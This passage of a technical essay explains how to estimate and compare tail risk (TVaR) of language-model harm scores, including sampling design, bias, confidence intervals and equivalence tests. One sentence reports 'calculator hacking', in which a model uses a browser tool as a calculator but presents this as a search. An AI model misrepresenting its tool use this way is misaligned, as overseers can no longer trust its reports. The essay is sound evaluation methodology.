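The pooled TVaR is at least as high as the TVaR of the per-prompt means, because averaging within prompts can lower the mean of the highest scores but never raise it. It is also at least as high as the average of the within-prompt TVaRs, just as the TVaR of pooled models is at least as high as the average of their separate TVaRs.

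With one output per prompt, an evaluator would see exactly one harmful output from Model E in every test. Model F would produce one on average, but none in 37% of tests. Repeating the test would help tell the models apart, because Model E's harmful output would always come from the same prompt.

### How many prompts, and how many outputs to each?

Drawing prompts first and then outputs within each prompt is called nested sampling. The best split between the two depends on where the variation lies. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) draws eight responses from each of four models to each of 200 prompts, and separates the two sources of variation in a prompt's average score $\bar{s}_x$. If $p_x$ is the chance that an output to prompt $x$ is harmful, and $K$ is the number of outputs per prompt, then

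$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_x) = \mathrm{Var}_x(p_x) + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right]$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and the second from chance within a prompt. The first term is 0.0099 for Model E and zero for Model F, while the second is zero for Model E and 0.0099/K for Model F. Moving from one output per prompt to eight cuts Model F's variance from 0.0099 to 0.0012 but leaves Model E's unchanged. If a model resembles E, only more prompts will make its average more precise. This is also why uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs.

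Eight outputs per prompt are far too few to estimate a tail within prompts, though they may be plenty for an average. Suppose an evaluator sampled eight outputs from Model F for each of a very large number of prompts. About 7.7% of the prompts would produce at least one harmful output by chance, and each of those would have an observed mean of 0.125 or more. The TVaR of the observed means at 0.99 would be too high, at about 0.16 when the true value is 0.01. The average of the within-prompt TVaRs would be too low. With eight scores, the worst 1% is only part of the highest score, so the average would be 0.077 instead of 1. An evaluator needs at least 100 outputs per prompt for a 1% tail to contain one whole output.

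### Which design suits which decision?

The pooled tail is the right one for estimating how much serious harm a service will cause in total, provided the prompts resemble real use. Models E and F should get the same figure here because they produce the same number of harmful outputs.

A developer deciding what to repair should look at the per-prompt means. Model E has one bad prompt, which the developer can block or train against. For Model F, the means would not identify a bad prompt, and a filter that checks every output would be more useful.

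The within-prompt tail matters when someone can retry a prompt. A person who asks Model F the same question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, whatever the question is. With 99 of Model E's prompts, retrying never produces a harmful answer. The worst of $K$ outputs is also a sensible statistic here, and perhaps easier to explain, but $K$ should be close to the number of attempts the evaluator expects people to make. I don't see a good reason to use 25 in general.

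Real models fall somewhere between E and F, and where they fall depends on the topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so these groups are rough, but the sorting is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

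### From test prompts to real traffic

Safety test sets deliberately contain a far higher proportion of sensitive and adversarial prompts than ordinary traffic does, because a test with few difficult prompts would need to be very large to find harmful outputs. The pooled TVaR of a test set therefore measures the tail for the test's own mix of prompts, which differs from the mix in real use.

If an evaluator can estimate how common each kind of prompt is in real use, they can reweight the scores. Each output gets the weight

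$$w_i = \frac{\text{share of its prompt category in traffic}}{\text{share of that category in the test}}$$

TVaR is the weighted average of the highest scores, taken from the top down until their weights add up to a share $1-\alpha$ of the total. If the last output would take the sum past that share, only the part of its weight needed to reach the share is counted.

For example, suppose an evaluation scores 500 outputs to sensitive prompts and 500 to ordinary ones. Of the outputs to sensitive prompts, 50 score 0.9. Of the outputs to ordinary prompts, 10 score 0.3. The rest score 0. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the unweighted tail is the 50 outputs at 0.9, so TVaR is 0.90.

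Now suppose only 2% of real traffic is sensitive. Each sensitive output gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each ordinary one gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The total weight is still 1,000, so the tail has a weight of 50. Outputs scoring 0.9 make up 2 of that 50, outputs scoring 0.3 make up 19.6, and outputs scoring 0 make up the rest. TVaR is therefore (2 × 0.9 + 19.6 × 0.3)/50 ≈ 0.154, about a sixth of the unweighted figure.

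Calculating TVaR separately for the two kinds of prompt and averaging the results by traffic share gives the wrong TVaR for the mixture. The separate TVaRs are 0.90 for sensitive prompts and 0.12 for ordinary ones, so their weighted average is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.136. The separate calculation includes only the worst 5% of the sensitive outputs, although 10% of them score 0.9. The TVaR of the mixture includes all of that 10%, because it takes the worst 5% of all traffic, whichever kind of prompt it comes from. Calculating the TVaR of a mixture therefore requires the scores themselves, not just the published TVaR for each category.

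Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In the example, ten ordinary outputs now supply about three quarters of the TVaR, so one or two more or fewer of them would change it noticeably. Reweighting also assumes that the sensitive prompts in the test behave like the sensitive prompts that users send. If the test includes prompts because earlier models failed on them, using the correct traffic share will not remove the resulting bias. Reweighting also cannot account for kinds of prompts that the test left out.

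The alternative is to sample real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI draws user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. After release, it can compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones. The unit is a message, so a person who sends a hundred messages counts a hundred times as much as a person who sends one.

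The researchers compared the traffic sample with a test built from difficult prompts, taken from production, on which models had misbehaved before. For the categories of misbehaviour that this test covered and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the traffic sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, they also used the relationship seen in earlier models to convert the difficult-prompt results into predicted rates, but the traffic sample was still more accurate in six of nine categories. This is decent evidence that results from a test of selected failures are hard to convert into a rate in real use. However, at least on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance, the traffic sample did not beat assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

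The shift in prompt mix between the old model's traffic and the new model's was a smaller problem than one might fear. The worst error was a 21-fold underestimate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without these differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

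Outside researchers have no access to this traffic, but WildChat, a public collection of chats, seems good enough for rough traffic weights. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports an average error of 2.44-fold with 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75-fold with recent production data.

Even real traffic provides little data on the rarest harms. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Harms that rare would barely raise TVaR at 0.99. A developer who worries about them also needs targeted tests, and should report the tail of those test scores separately from the traffic figure.

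### Decoding settings

Two evaluators can use the same model, prompts and scorer and still measure different harm distributions, because generation settings affect which outputs can occur. Greedy decoding, the extreme case, would probably return a harmless answer to every one of Model F's prompts, since 99% of the outputs to each prompt are harmless. Model F's TVaR would then fall from 1 to 0, while Model E's would remain 1.

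A higher temperature makes responses more varied but not always more harmful. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests got more than one label across five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the range was 13% to 24%. Greedy decoding should give no variation, and Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that some of the text had become too incoherent to help anyone. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, so the same incoherent text could raise Broadwater's failure rate and lower Larsen's compliance rate.

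Excluding unlikely tokens can remove part of the tail. If a test uses nucleus sampling, as Zhou's did, but the deployed model samples from all tokens, the test will miss every harmful output that needs one of the excluded tokens. A short length limit can also remove part of the tail. *Whispering Experts* stops each completion after 20 tokens, which leaves little room for detailed dangerous instructions.

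The safest choice is to test with the deployed product's settings and system prompt, and to record them. Too few evaluations do this. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports its temperature, length limit and system prompt, but it leaves nucleus sampling and the random seed at the provider's defaults and does not record the exact model version, so nobody could reliably sample from the same harm distribution again.

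### Refusals scored as zero

Most scorers give a refusal a score at or near 0. If a share $r$ of outputs are refusals with a score of exactly 0, and at least $1-\alpha$ of outputs are not refusals, then the worst $1-\alpha$ of all outputs is the worst

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-r}$$

of the outputs that are not refusals. In Larsen's study, Qwen3-8B refused 92.5% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78.5%. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail would cover the worst two thirds of Qwen's other responses but only the worst 23% of Gemma's. Qwen's TVaR could therefore be lower even if its harmful answers were just as bad as Gemma's.

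Scoring a refusal as zero harm is right for a harmful request, because the refusal prevents the harm. But a model that refused everything would have a TVaR of 0 and be useless. Abhishek and colleagues warn that low scores in their study may reflect refusals or evasive answers instead of safe help. Reporting TVaR only for the answered prompts does not solve the problem, since a cautious model and a permissive one answer different prompts. It is better to include refusals in the TVaR and report separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests alongside it.

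## How is TVaR calculated from sampled outputs, and how uncertain is it?

The usual way to estimate TVaR is to treat the observed scores as if they were the whole harm distribution. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator, and it takes four steps:

1. Sample $n$ outputs from the model.
2. Give each output a harm score.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, so that $s_{(1)}$ is the worst.
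4. Calculate the tail count $k = n(1-\alpha)$ and average the top $k$ scores.

If $k$ is not a whole number, the next score down gets the remaining fraction as its weight. With $\lfloor k \rfloor$ for $k$ rounded down,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor k\rfloor} s_{(i)} + (k-\lfloor k\rfloor)\,s_{(\lfloor k\rfloor+1)}\right)$$

For Model B, $k$ is 2 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 1 at $\alpha = 0.95$, which gives the same 0.55 and 0.90 as the integral. At $\alpha = 0.93$, $k$ is 1.4, so the estimate is (0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20)/1.4 = 0.70.

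The fractional part of $k$ matters even when $k$ should be whole, because computers store most decimals inexactly. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 20 × (1 − 0.9) comes out slightly below 2. Code that rounds this down would average one score instead of two and return 0.90 for Model B instead of 0.55. The formula above avoids this error because it gives the second score a weight of almost exactly 1.

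If $k$ is less than 1, as it is for a TVaR at 0.999 from 100 outputs, the estimate is just the highest score.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

The plug-in estimate has a downward bias, meaning that its average over many repeated samples is below the true TVaR. The minimisation form of TVaR gives a short proof. For a sample, replace the mean over the harm distribution with the mean over the observed scores:

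$$G_n(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^n (s_i-\eta)^+$$

The plug-in estimate is the minimum of $G_n$, so it cannot be greater than the value of $G_n$ at the true VaR. Taking averages over repeated samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{TVaR}}_\alpha\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[G_n(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha$$

The bias arises because the sample determines the threshold $\eta$ as well as the excesses above it. The proof does not require independent outputs, so it also holds when an evaluator draws several outputs per prompt.

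To see how large the bias can be, suppose Model B's twenty scores were its whole harm distribution: 90% of outputs score 0.05, 5% score 0.20 and 5% score 0.90. The true TVaR at 0.9 is then 0.55. A fresh sample of twenty outputs can give six different estimates:

| Top two scores in the sample | Estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 26.4% |
| 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.55 | 24.2% |
| 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.475 | 13.5% |
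| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 10.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.125 | 13.5% |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 12.2% |

The estimates average 0.48, which is about 0.07 too low. This bias is a smaller problem than the spread of the estimates, which range from 0.05 to 0.90.

The bias also shrinks faster than the random error as the sample grows. Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, show that for $n$ scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bias is $-\alpha/(2(n+1))$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, that is −0.021 with 20 outputs and −0.002 with 200. A tenfold increase in the sample cuts the bias about tenfold but the random error only about threefold.

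An evaluator can estimate the bias with the bootstrap, which uses the observed scores as a stand-in for the true distribution. The evaluator draws many new samples of size $n$ from these scores, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic for each one. If the recalculated values average 0.07 below the original estimate, the original is probably about 0.07 below the true value. The table above shows the bootstrap distribution for Model B, calculated exactly instead of by random resampling. The corrected estimate would be 0.55 + 0.07 = 0.62.

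Kim and Hardy prove that this correction always raises the estimate, which is the right direction. They tested it on simulated insurance losses, with 20,000 samples from each of three loss models. For one model at $\alpha = 0.95$ and $n = 200$, the correction removed nearly all of a 2.7% bias. But the total error rose slightly, from 17.1% to 17.3% of the true value, because the corrected estimates varied more. They quote a rule of thumb that the correction is worth using if the bias exceeds a quarter of the standard error. For Model B the ratio of bias to standard error is 0.23, so the correction is optional even with only two scores in the tail.

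Because of this bias, a model tested with 200 outputs gets a slightly lower TVaR on average than an identical model tested with 20,000.

### The standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. For a mean, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The standard error of TVaR has a similar formula for large samples, which also follows from the minimisation form.

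A sample's VaR differs somewhat from the true VaR. But $G_n$ is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the threshold hardly changes the result, and we can treat the threshold as if it were the true VaR. The estimate is then approximately an ordinary average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TVaR}}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{(s_i-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

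Only the excess $(s_i-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+$ varies between outputs. It equals $\max(s_i, \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)$ minus a constant, so the two have the same standard deviation, and

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(S,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\big)}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{n}}$$

To estimate the standard error of TVaR, the evaluator raises every score below the sample's VaR up to VaR, then divides the standard deviation of the adjusted scores by one minus the VaR level times the square root of the number of scores. Model B's VaR at 0.9 is 0.05, and none of its 20 scores is lower, so the scores don't change and their standard deviation is 0.191. Dividing by 0.1 × √20 = 0.447 gives a standard error of about 0.43 for a TVaR estimate of 0.55.

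That standard error isn't accurate for Model B, because the formula assumes a large sample and a quantile function that doesn't jump at $\alpha$. The six possible estimates in the table have a standard deviation of 0.31. With an error of either size, twenty scores are too few to show which model has the higher TVaR. More than a quarter of the possible samples would give Model B an estimated TVaR below Model A's 0.15.

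Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, derived an equivalent formula for insurers, who often call TVaR the conditional tail expectation (CTE). It splits the uncertainty into two parts:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S \mid S>\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha) + \alpha\,(\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{k}$$

The first part is the variance of the scores in the tail. Manistre and Hancock's *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008) explains that the second part arises because the evaluator also has to estimate where the tail begins. Treating the top $k$ scores as a sample of their own and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$ is an easy mistake that omits the second part. If the excesses above VaR follow an exponential distribution, the two parts are nearly equal at $\alpha = 0.95$, and the correct standard error is 1.4 times the mistaken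 one.

The formula holds up well in small samples from a smooth distribution. One of Kim and Hardy's loss models is a Pareto distribution with a heavy tail, for which the formula can be calculated exactly and compared with their simulations. All errors here are percentages of the true TVaR:

| α | n | k | Bias in simulation | Standard deviation in simulation | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
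| 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 | −0.3% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | −1.3% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | −5.9% | 31.5% | 33.8% |

However, the last column uses the true distribution, which no evaluator has. A standard error estimated from the sample is unreliable when $k$ is small, and it tends to be too small when the TVaR estimate is too low. For example, in 12% of samples from Model B, all twenty outputs score 0.05, which gives a TVaR estimate of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.

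### Normal intervals and the bootstrap

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimates are normally distributed.

This assumption is reasonable for large samples because plug-in TVaR is an L-statistic, a well-understood type of estimator. An L-statistic is a weighted sum of the sorted data, with weights that depend only on rank. The median, for example, puts all the weight on the middle value. Plug-in TVaR gives each of the top $k$ scores a weight of $1/k$ and the rest zero, except that the score at the tail's boundary gets a partial weight when the tail doesn't contain a whole number of scores.

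*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory of L-statistics to language model harm scores. It shows that the error of the estimate, divided by its estimated standard error, approaches a standard normal distribution as $n$ grows. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, which is true of most harm scores, and that their distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. Scores from a judge that returns only five values don't have a continuous distribution. For TVaR, the paper gives the same standard error as above. Its more general variance formula, as printed in its discrete form, contains ranks but no scores, so anyone implementing the method should use the TVaR version.

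For Model B, the normal interval runs from −0.29 to 1.39, although scores can only be between 0 and 1. Intervals calculated this way would also miss the true TVaR about 43% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%, if the twenty scores were the whole distribution and an evaluator repeatedly drew twenty outputs from it.

The bootstrap avoids the normal assumption. The evaluator resamples the scores several thousand times, calculates TVaR each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, called a percentile interval. For Model B it runs from 0.05 to 0.90, which stays on the scale. But a bootstrap can only reuse scores that are already in the sample. In 36% of Model B's samples, no output scores 0.90, so no resample can produce a TVaR above 0.20. The bootstrap interval therefore misses the true value at least 36% of the time.

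A sample that happens to contain no severe output looks the same as one from a model that never produces any, so no method based only on the observed scores can solve this problem. Kim and Hardy note that the bootstrap cannot remove the sampling error of the original data. The remedy is either a larger $k$ or an explicit allowance for unseen outputs.

### Bounds that hold for any sample size

Finite-sample bounds make that allowance by assuming that part of the tail could have the highest possible score. They are valid for any $n$, including twenty, but they give a much wider interval.

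The oldest ingredient is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It limits how far the observed share of scores at or below any value can be from the true share. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is nowhere more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

An upper bound on TVaR is the TVaR of the sample after the lowest share $\varepsilon$ of scores is replaced with the highest possible score. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $1-\alpha$, the replacement scores fill the whole tail and the bound equals the highest possible score. For twenty scores and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.30, so the upper bound for Model B is 1.

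The DKW bound is looser than necessary near the ends of a distribution because it allows the same gap between the observed and true shares everywhere, even though the observed share is much more precise near the ends than in the middle. The Berk–Jones bound uses the exact distribution of each ranked score's position, so it allows much less unseen probability above the highest scores.

Two other bounds apply directly to TVaR, one from Brown (2007) and one from Thomas and Learned-Miller's *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019), which compares them. Thomas and Learned-Miller's lower bound is always tighter than Brown's. Their upper bound, which matters more for harm, uses a one-sided form of DKW and was tighter in most but not all of their tests. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still describes their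 bounds as state of the art.

The methods are easiest to compare on one case. Suppose harm scores follow $F(s) = 1-(1-s)^9$ between 0 and 1, a smooth distribution with a mean of 0.10. Its TVaR at 0.95 is 0.355. An evaluator draws 2,000 outputs, so $k$ is 100, and for simplicity the sorted scores fall exactly where the distribution predicts. The upper limits with 95% confidence are approximately as follows:

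| Method | Upper limit | What it assumes besides independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.37 | large k, no jump in the quantiles at α |
| Bootstrap | 0.37 | large k |
| Berk–Jones | 0.43 | known highest possible score, continuous distribution |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 0.73 | known highest possible score |
| DKW, as Chen and colleagues use it | 0.77 | known highest possible score |
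| Brown | 0.81 | known lowest and highest possible scores, continuous distribution |

The DKW limit is more than twice the estimate because, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, it allows for 3% of all outputs to have a score of 1. If 3% did, the chance of seeing none among 2,000 sampled outputs would be less than one in $10^{26}$. The Berk–Jones limit allows for only about 0.35% of outputs to score above the highest observed score.

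Brown's bound is the loosest here but compares better at stricter levels. Thomas (2020) notes in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, a published correction to the 2019 paper, that the newer bound's margin grows with $1/(1-\alpha)$, while Brown's grows with the square root of that quantity. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the same distribution has a TVaR of 0.46. With 20,000 outputs, Brown's upper limit is about 0.78 and Thomas and Learned-Miller's is about 0.94.

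The correction also fixes an error that could mislead evaluators. The original paper said that the upper bound doesn't depend on the highest possible value, but it is actually the lowest possible value that has no effect. This makes no difference for a classifier with scores from 0 to 1, but the bounds in the table that need a highest possible score won't work on an open-ended scale, such as the log-odds of those scores. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) derives bounds for unlimited scores. It uses the ordinary plug-in estimator for light tails. For heavy tails, it has to use an estimator that cuts off extreme values and assume a limit on how large the scores typically are.

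Chen and colleagues compared three of the methods on real model outputs. They generated 40 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and used upper limits on TVaR to decide which responses to filter out. They set each filter on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the other 40%. All three methods kept TVaR below the target. The normal approximation came closest to the target, and DKW stayed furthest below it. As the tail level rose from 0.5 to 0.9, DKW and Berk–Jones fell further below the target, while the normal approximation stayed about equally close. The approximation therefore seems safe with thousands of prompts and a tail level no higher than 0.9, but this test doesn't show whether it is safe when the tail contains only ten outputs.

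For routine reporting, the bootstrap is a good default if $k$ is at least in the high tens, and it adapts easily to the comparisons discussed below. If a release decision depends on TVaR staying under a limit, the Berk–Jones bound is the better choice even though it is wider, because a sample can easily miss the outputs that would change the decision.

### How many outputs are enough?

Precision depends on $k$ much more directly than on $n$:

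| Outputs n | k at α = 0.90 | k at α = 0.95 | k at α = 0.99 | k at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Smallest n for a DKW limit below the top of the scale | 185 | 738 | about 18,400 | about 1.8 million |

The last row uses $\delta = 0.05$. Abhishek and colleagues had 901 outputs per model, so $k$ is about 45 at $\alpha = 0.95$ and 9 at $\alpha = 0.99$.

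For planning, it helps to assume that the excesses above VaR are roughly exponential. The two-part formula then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx (\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{1+\alpha}{k}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.95$, the standard error is 44% of the distance between VaR and TVaR with $k = 10$, 14% with $k = 100$ and 4% with $k = 1{,}000$. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs. Heavier tails need more outputs for the same precision. Estimating a tail index, which describes the tail's shape instead of its average, has a separate sample size requirement that is usually larger.

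Even a $k$ of 200 can leave a lot of sampling error. In the pilot with Qwen2.5-3B, Zhou also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, at 5%, 25% and 50% of its typical size, and sampled 2,000 completions each time. TVaR at 0.9 was 0.0206 without noise and 0.0208, 0.0156 and 0.0217 with increasing amounts. The 25% run alone would suggest that noise reduced TVaR by about a quarter. A real effect of noise would be unlikely to lower TVaR at 25% and raise it again at 50%, so most of the difference is probably sampling error.

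### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models has the worse tail, so they need the uncertainty of the difference between the two TVaRs.

When comparing two TVaR estimates, it is better to calculate a confidence interval for their difference than to use the common shortcut of checking whether their separate intervals overlap. The shortcut is too strict. If the estimates are independent and have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds 3.9 standard errors, whereas in a direct test the difference is significant above 2.8.

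If both models answered the same prompts, the calculation should use that fact. A provocative prompt tends to raise both scores, so the two estimates go up and down together depending on which prompts are in the sample, and part of the error cancels in the difference. A paired bootstrap preserves this connection:

1. Draw $n$ prompts with replacement from the shared set.
2. For each drawn prompt, take the scores of both models.
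3. Calculate the two TVaRs and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling each model's scores separately would lose the pairing and usually give an interval that is too wide. There is also a large-sample formula, which applies the earlier standard error to the difference on each prompt:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} \approx \frac{\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(S_A,\mathrm{VaR}_A)-\max(S_B,\mathrm{VaR}_B)\big)}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{n}}$$

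Pairing helps more when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated. In Abhishek and colleagues' data, the variance shares for prompts and models imply a correlation of about 0.30 between two models' scores on the same prompt. If the correlation were as strong in the tail, pairing would reduce the standard error by about a sixth, as much as using 43% more prompts would.

### When each prompt has several outputs

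Outputs to the same prompt are not independent, but the formulas so far treat every output as an independent draw. This can make a result look far more precise than it is.

Models E and F each had 100 prompts with 100 outputs per prompt, and 1% of each model's outputs were harmful. At $\alpha = 0.95$, each model's tail contains 500 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, so the pooled TVaR is 0.20. When individual outputs are resampled, the number of harmful ones has a standard deviation of about 10, so the standard error of the TVaR is 0.02 for both models.

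For Model E, this standard error is too small by a factor of ten. All its harmful outputs came from one prompt, and a new set of 100 prompts from the same source might contain no prompts like it, or two. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole prompts and keeping all the outputs of each. Model E's bad prompt is missing from 37% of resamples, and the TVaR for those is 0. In others it appears two or three times, and the TVaR is 0.40 or 0.60. The resulting standard error is 0.20. For Model F, whose harmful outputs are scattered at random over the prompts, the clustered bootstrap still gives about 0.02.

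Treating outputs as independent understates the variance of the TVaR estimate by a factor of $1+(K-1)\rho$, where $K$ is the number of outputs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between outputs to the same prompt, measured on $\max(S,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)$. With 10 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the correct standard error is almost twice the naive one.

The same applies to anything else that links outputs. If a test set contains 25 paraphrases of every question, the evaluator should resample whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. If the test has a fixed number of prompts from each risk category, they should resample within categories so that every resample has the same mix. To compare two models, they can resample prompts and keep all of both models' outputs for each one, which makes the bootstrap both paired and clustered.

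Resampling prompts is appropriate when the prompts represent a larger population, such as the requests that users might send. If an evaluator only wants to know how a model behaves on one fixed benchmark, resampling outputs within each prompt is enough. The resulting interval will often be much narrower, but it doesn't support claims about other prompts.

### Many comparisons

Four models form six pairs. If all four had the same TVaR and an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference would be about 26% with independent tests. These tests share models, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

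A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs. Zhou used it to compare four models, which form six pairs, so the level was 0.05/6, or about 0.8% per pair. Each interval then has to be about 35% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the level falls to 0.11% per pair. Only five or six of 10,000 bootstrap resamples then lie beyond each end of the interval, so the evaluator should run many more resamples or use the standard error formula.

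The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator looked at, including those at other tail levels or with other scorers. An evaluator who tests six pairs at five tail levels and reports the most striking result has made thirty comparisons.

### Showing that two models are equally safe

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two models have the same tail. For example, Models A and B have TVaRs at 0.9 of 0.15 and 0.55, a difference of 0.40, and the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.75. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the same data are consistent with Model B's worst outputs being six times as harmful as Model A's.

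Zhou points out that a test can miss large differences between models when there are few outputs, while even a negligible difference can be statistically significant when there are very many. Neither result shows whether two models are equal for practical purposes.

An equivalence test checks whether two models differ by less than an amount that matters. The evaluator chooses the largest difference that would not matter before looking at the data. The models count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within that distance of zero, so a small sample with a wide interval fails the test instead of passing by default. Zhou used 95% bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples. A 90% interval would be enough for a test at the 5% level, because the test consists of two one-sided checks.

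Choosing the band is the hard part. Zhou converted the Detoxify scores to log-odds and allowed a difference of 0.20 in TVaR, equivalent to about 22% in typical tail toxicity, but only 0.10 in the mean. The band for TVaR was wider partly because TVaR estimates are noisier. A wider band makes the test easier to pass, but its width should depend on how much extra harm would be acceptable, and noise is a reason to collect more outputs instead.

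The number of outputs also limits how narrow the band in an equivalence test can be. Suppose two models both follow the smooth distribution used to compare the bounds, with a TVaR of 0.355 at $\alpha = 0.95$, and each produces 2,000 outputs on different prompts. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.026 on either side of the estimate, so the models could never pass an equivalence test with a band of 0.02, even though they are identical. A test for a difference would have an 80% chance of detecting one only if the true TVaRs were at least 0.038 apart, about a tenth of their value.

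## Why do a few top scores and the scoring scale decide the result?

If one of the $k$ tail scores rises by $d$, TVaR rises by $d/k$, but the mean of all $n$ scores rises by only $d/n$. If the scorer had given Model B's worst output 1.00 instead of 0.90, with twenty outputs and a tail count of 2 at $\alpha = 0.9$, TVaR would rise by 0.1/2 = 0.05 and the mean by 0.1/20 = 0.005. TVaR is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as sensitive as the mean to a change in a tail score, which is ten times at $\alpha = 0.9$ and a hundred times at 0.99.

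A score outside the tail has no effect on TVaR until it rises above the lowest score inside. It then replaces that score, and TVaR rises by the difference between the two, divided by $k$.

An evaluator can check how much one output matters by leaving it out. Without the 0.90, Model B has nineteen outputs and a tail count of 1.9, and its TVaR falls from 0.55 to 0.13. The 0.13 is worth reporting too, because few readers would guess that one output makes so much difference.

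### The influence function

Statisticians describe this kind of sensitivity with an influence function, which is the rate at which a statistic changes as one mixes a small share of outputs with score $x$ into the distribution. For TVaR it is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{(x-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+}{1-\alpha} - \mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha$$

This follows from the approximation used for the standard error, which treats TVaR as an ordinary average with one term per output. An output that scores $x$ contributes the term $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + (x-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+/(1-\alpha)$, and its influence is that term minus the average.

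For scores below VaR, the function is constant and slightly negative, because an extra harmless output makes the sample larger and the worst 5% then includes slightly lower scores. Above VaR, the function is a straight line with slope $1/(1-\alpha)$, because the tail holds a share $1-\alpha$ of the outputs, so each one has $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as much weight in the tail's average as in the average of all outputs.

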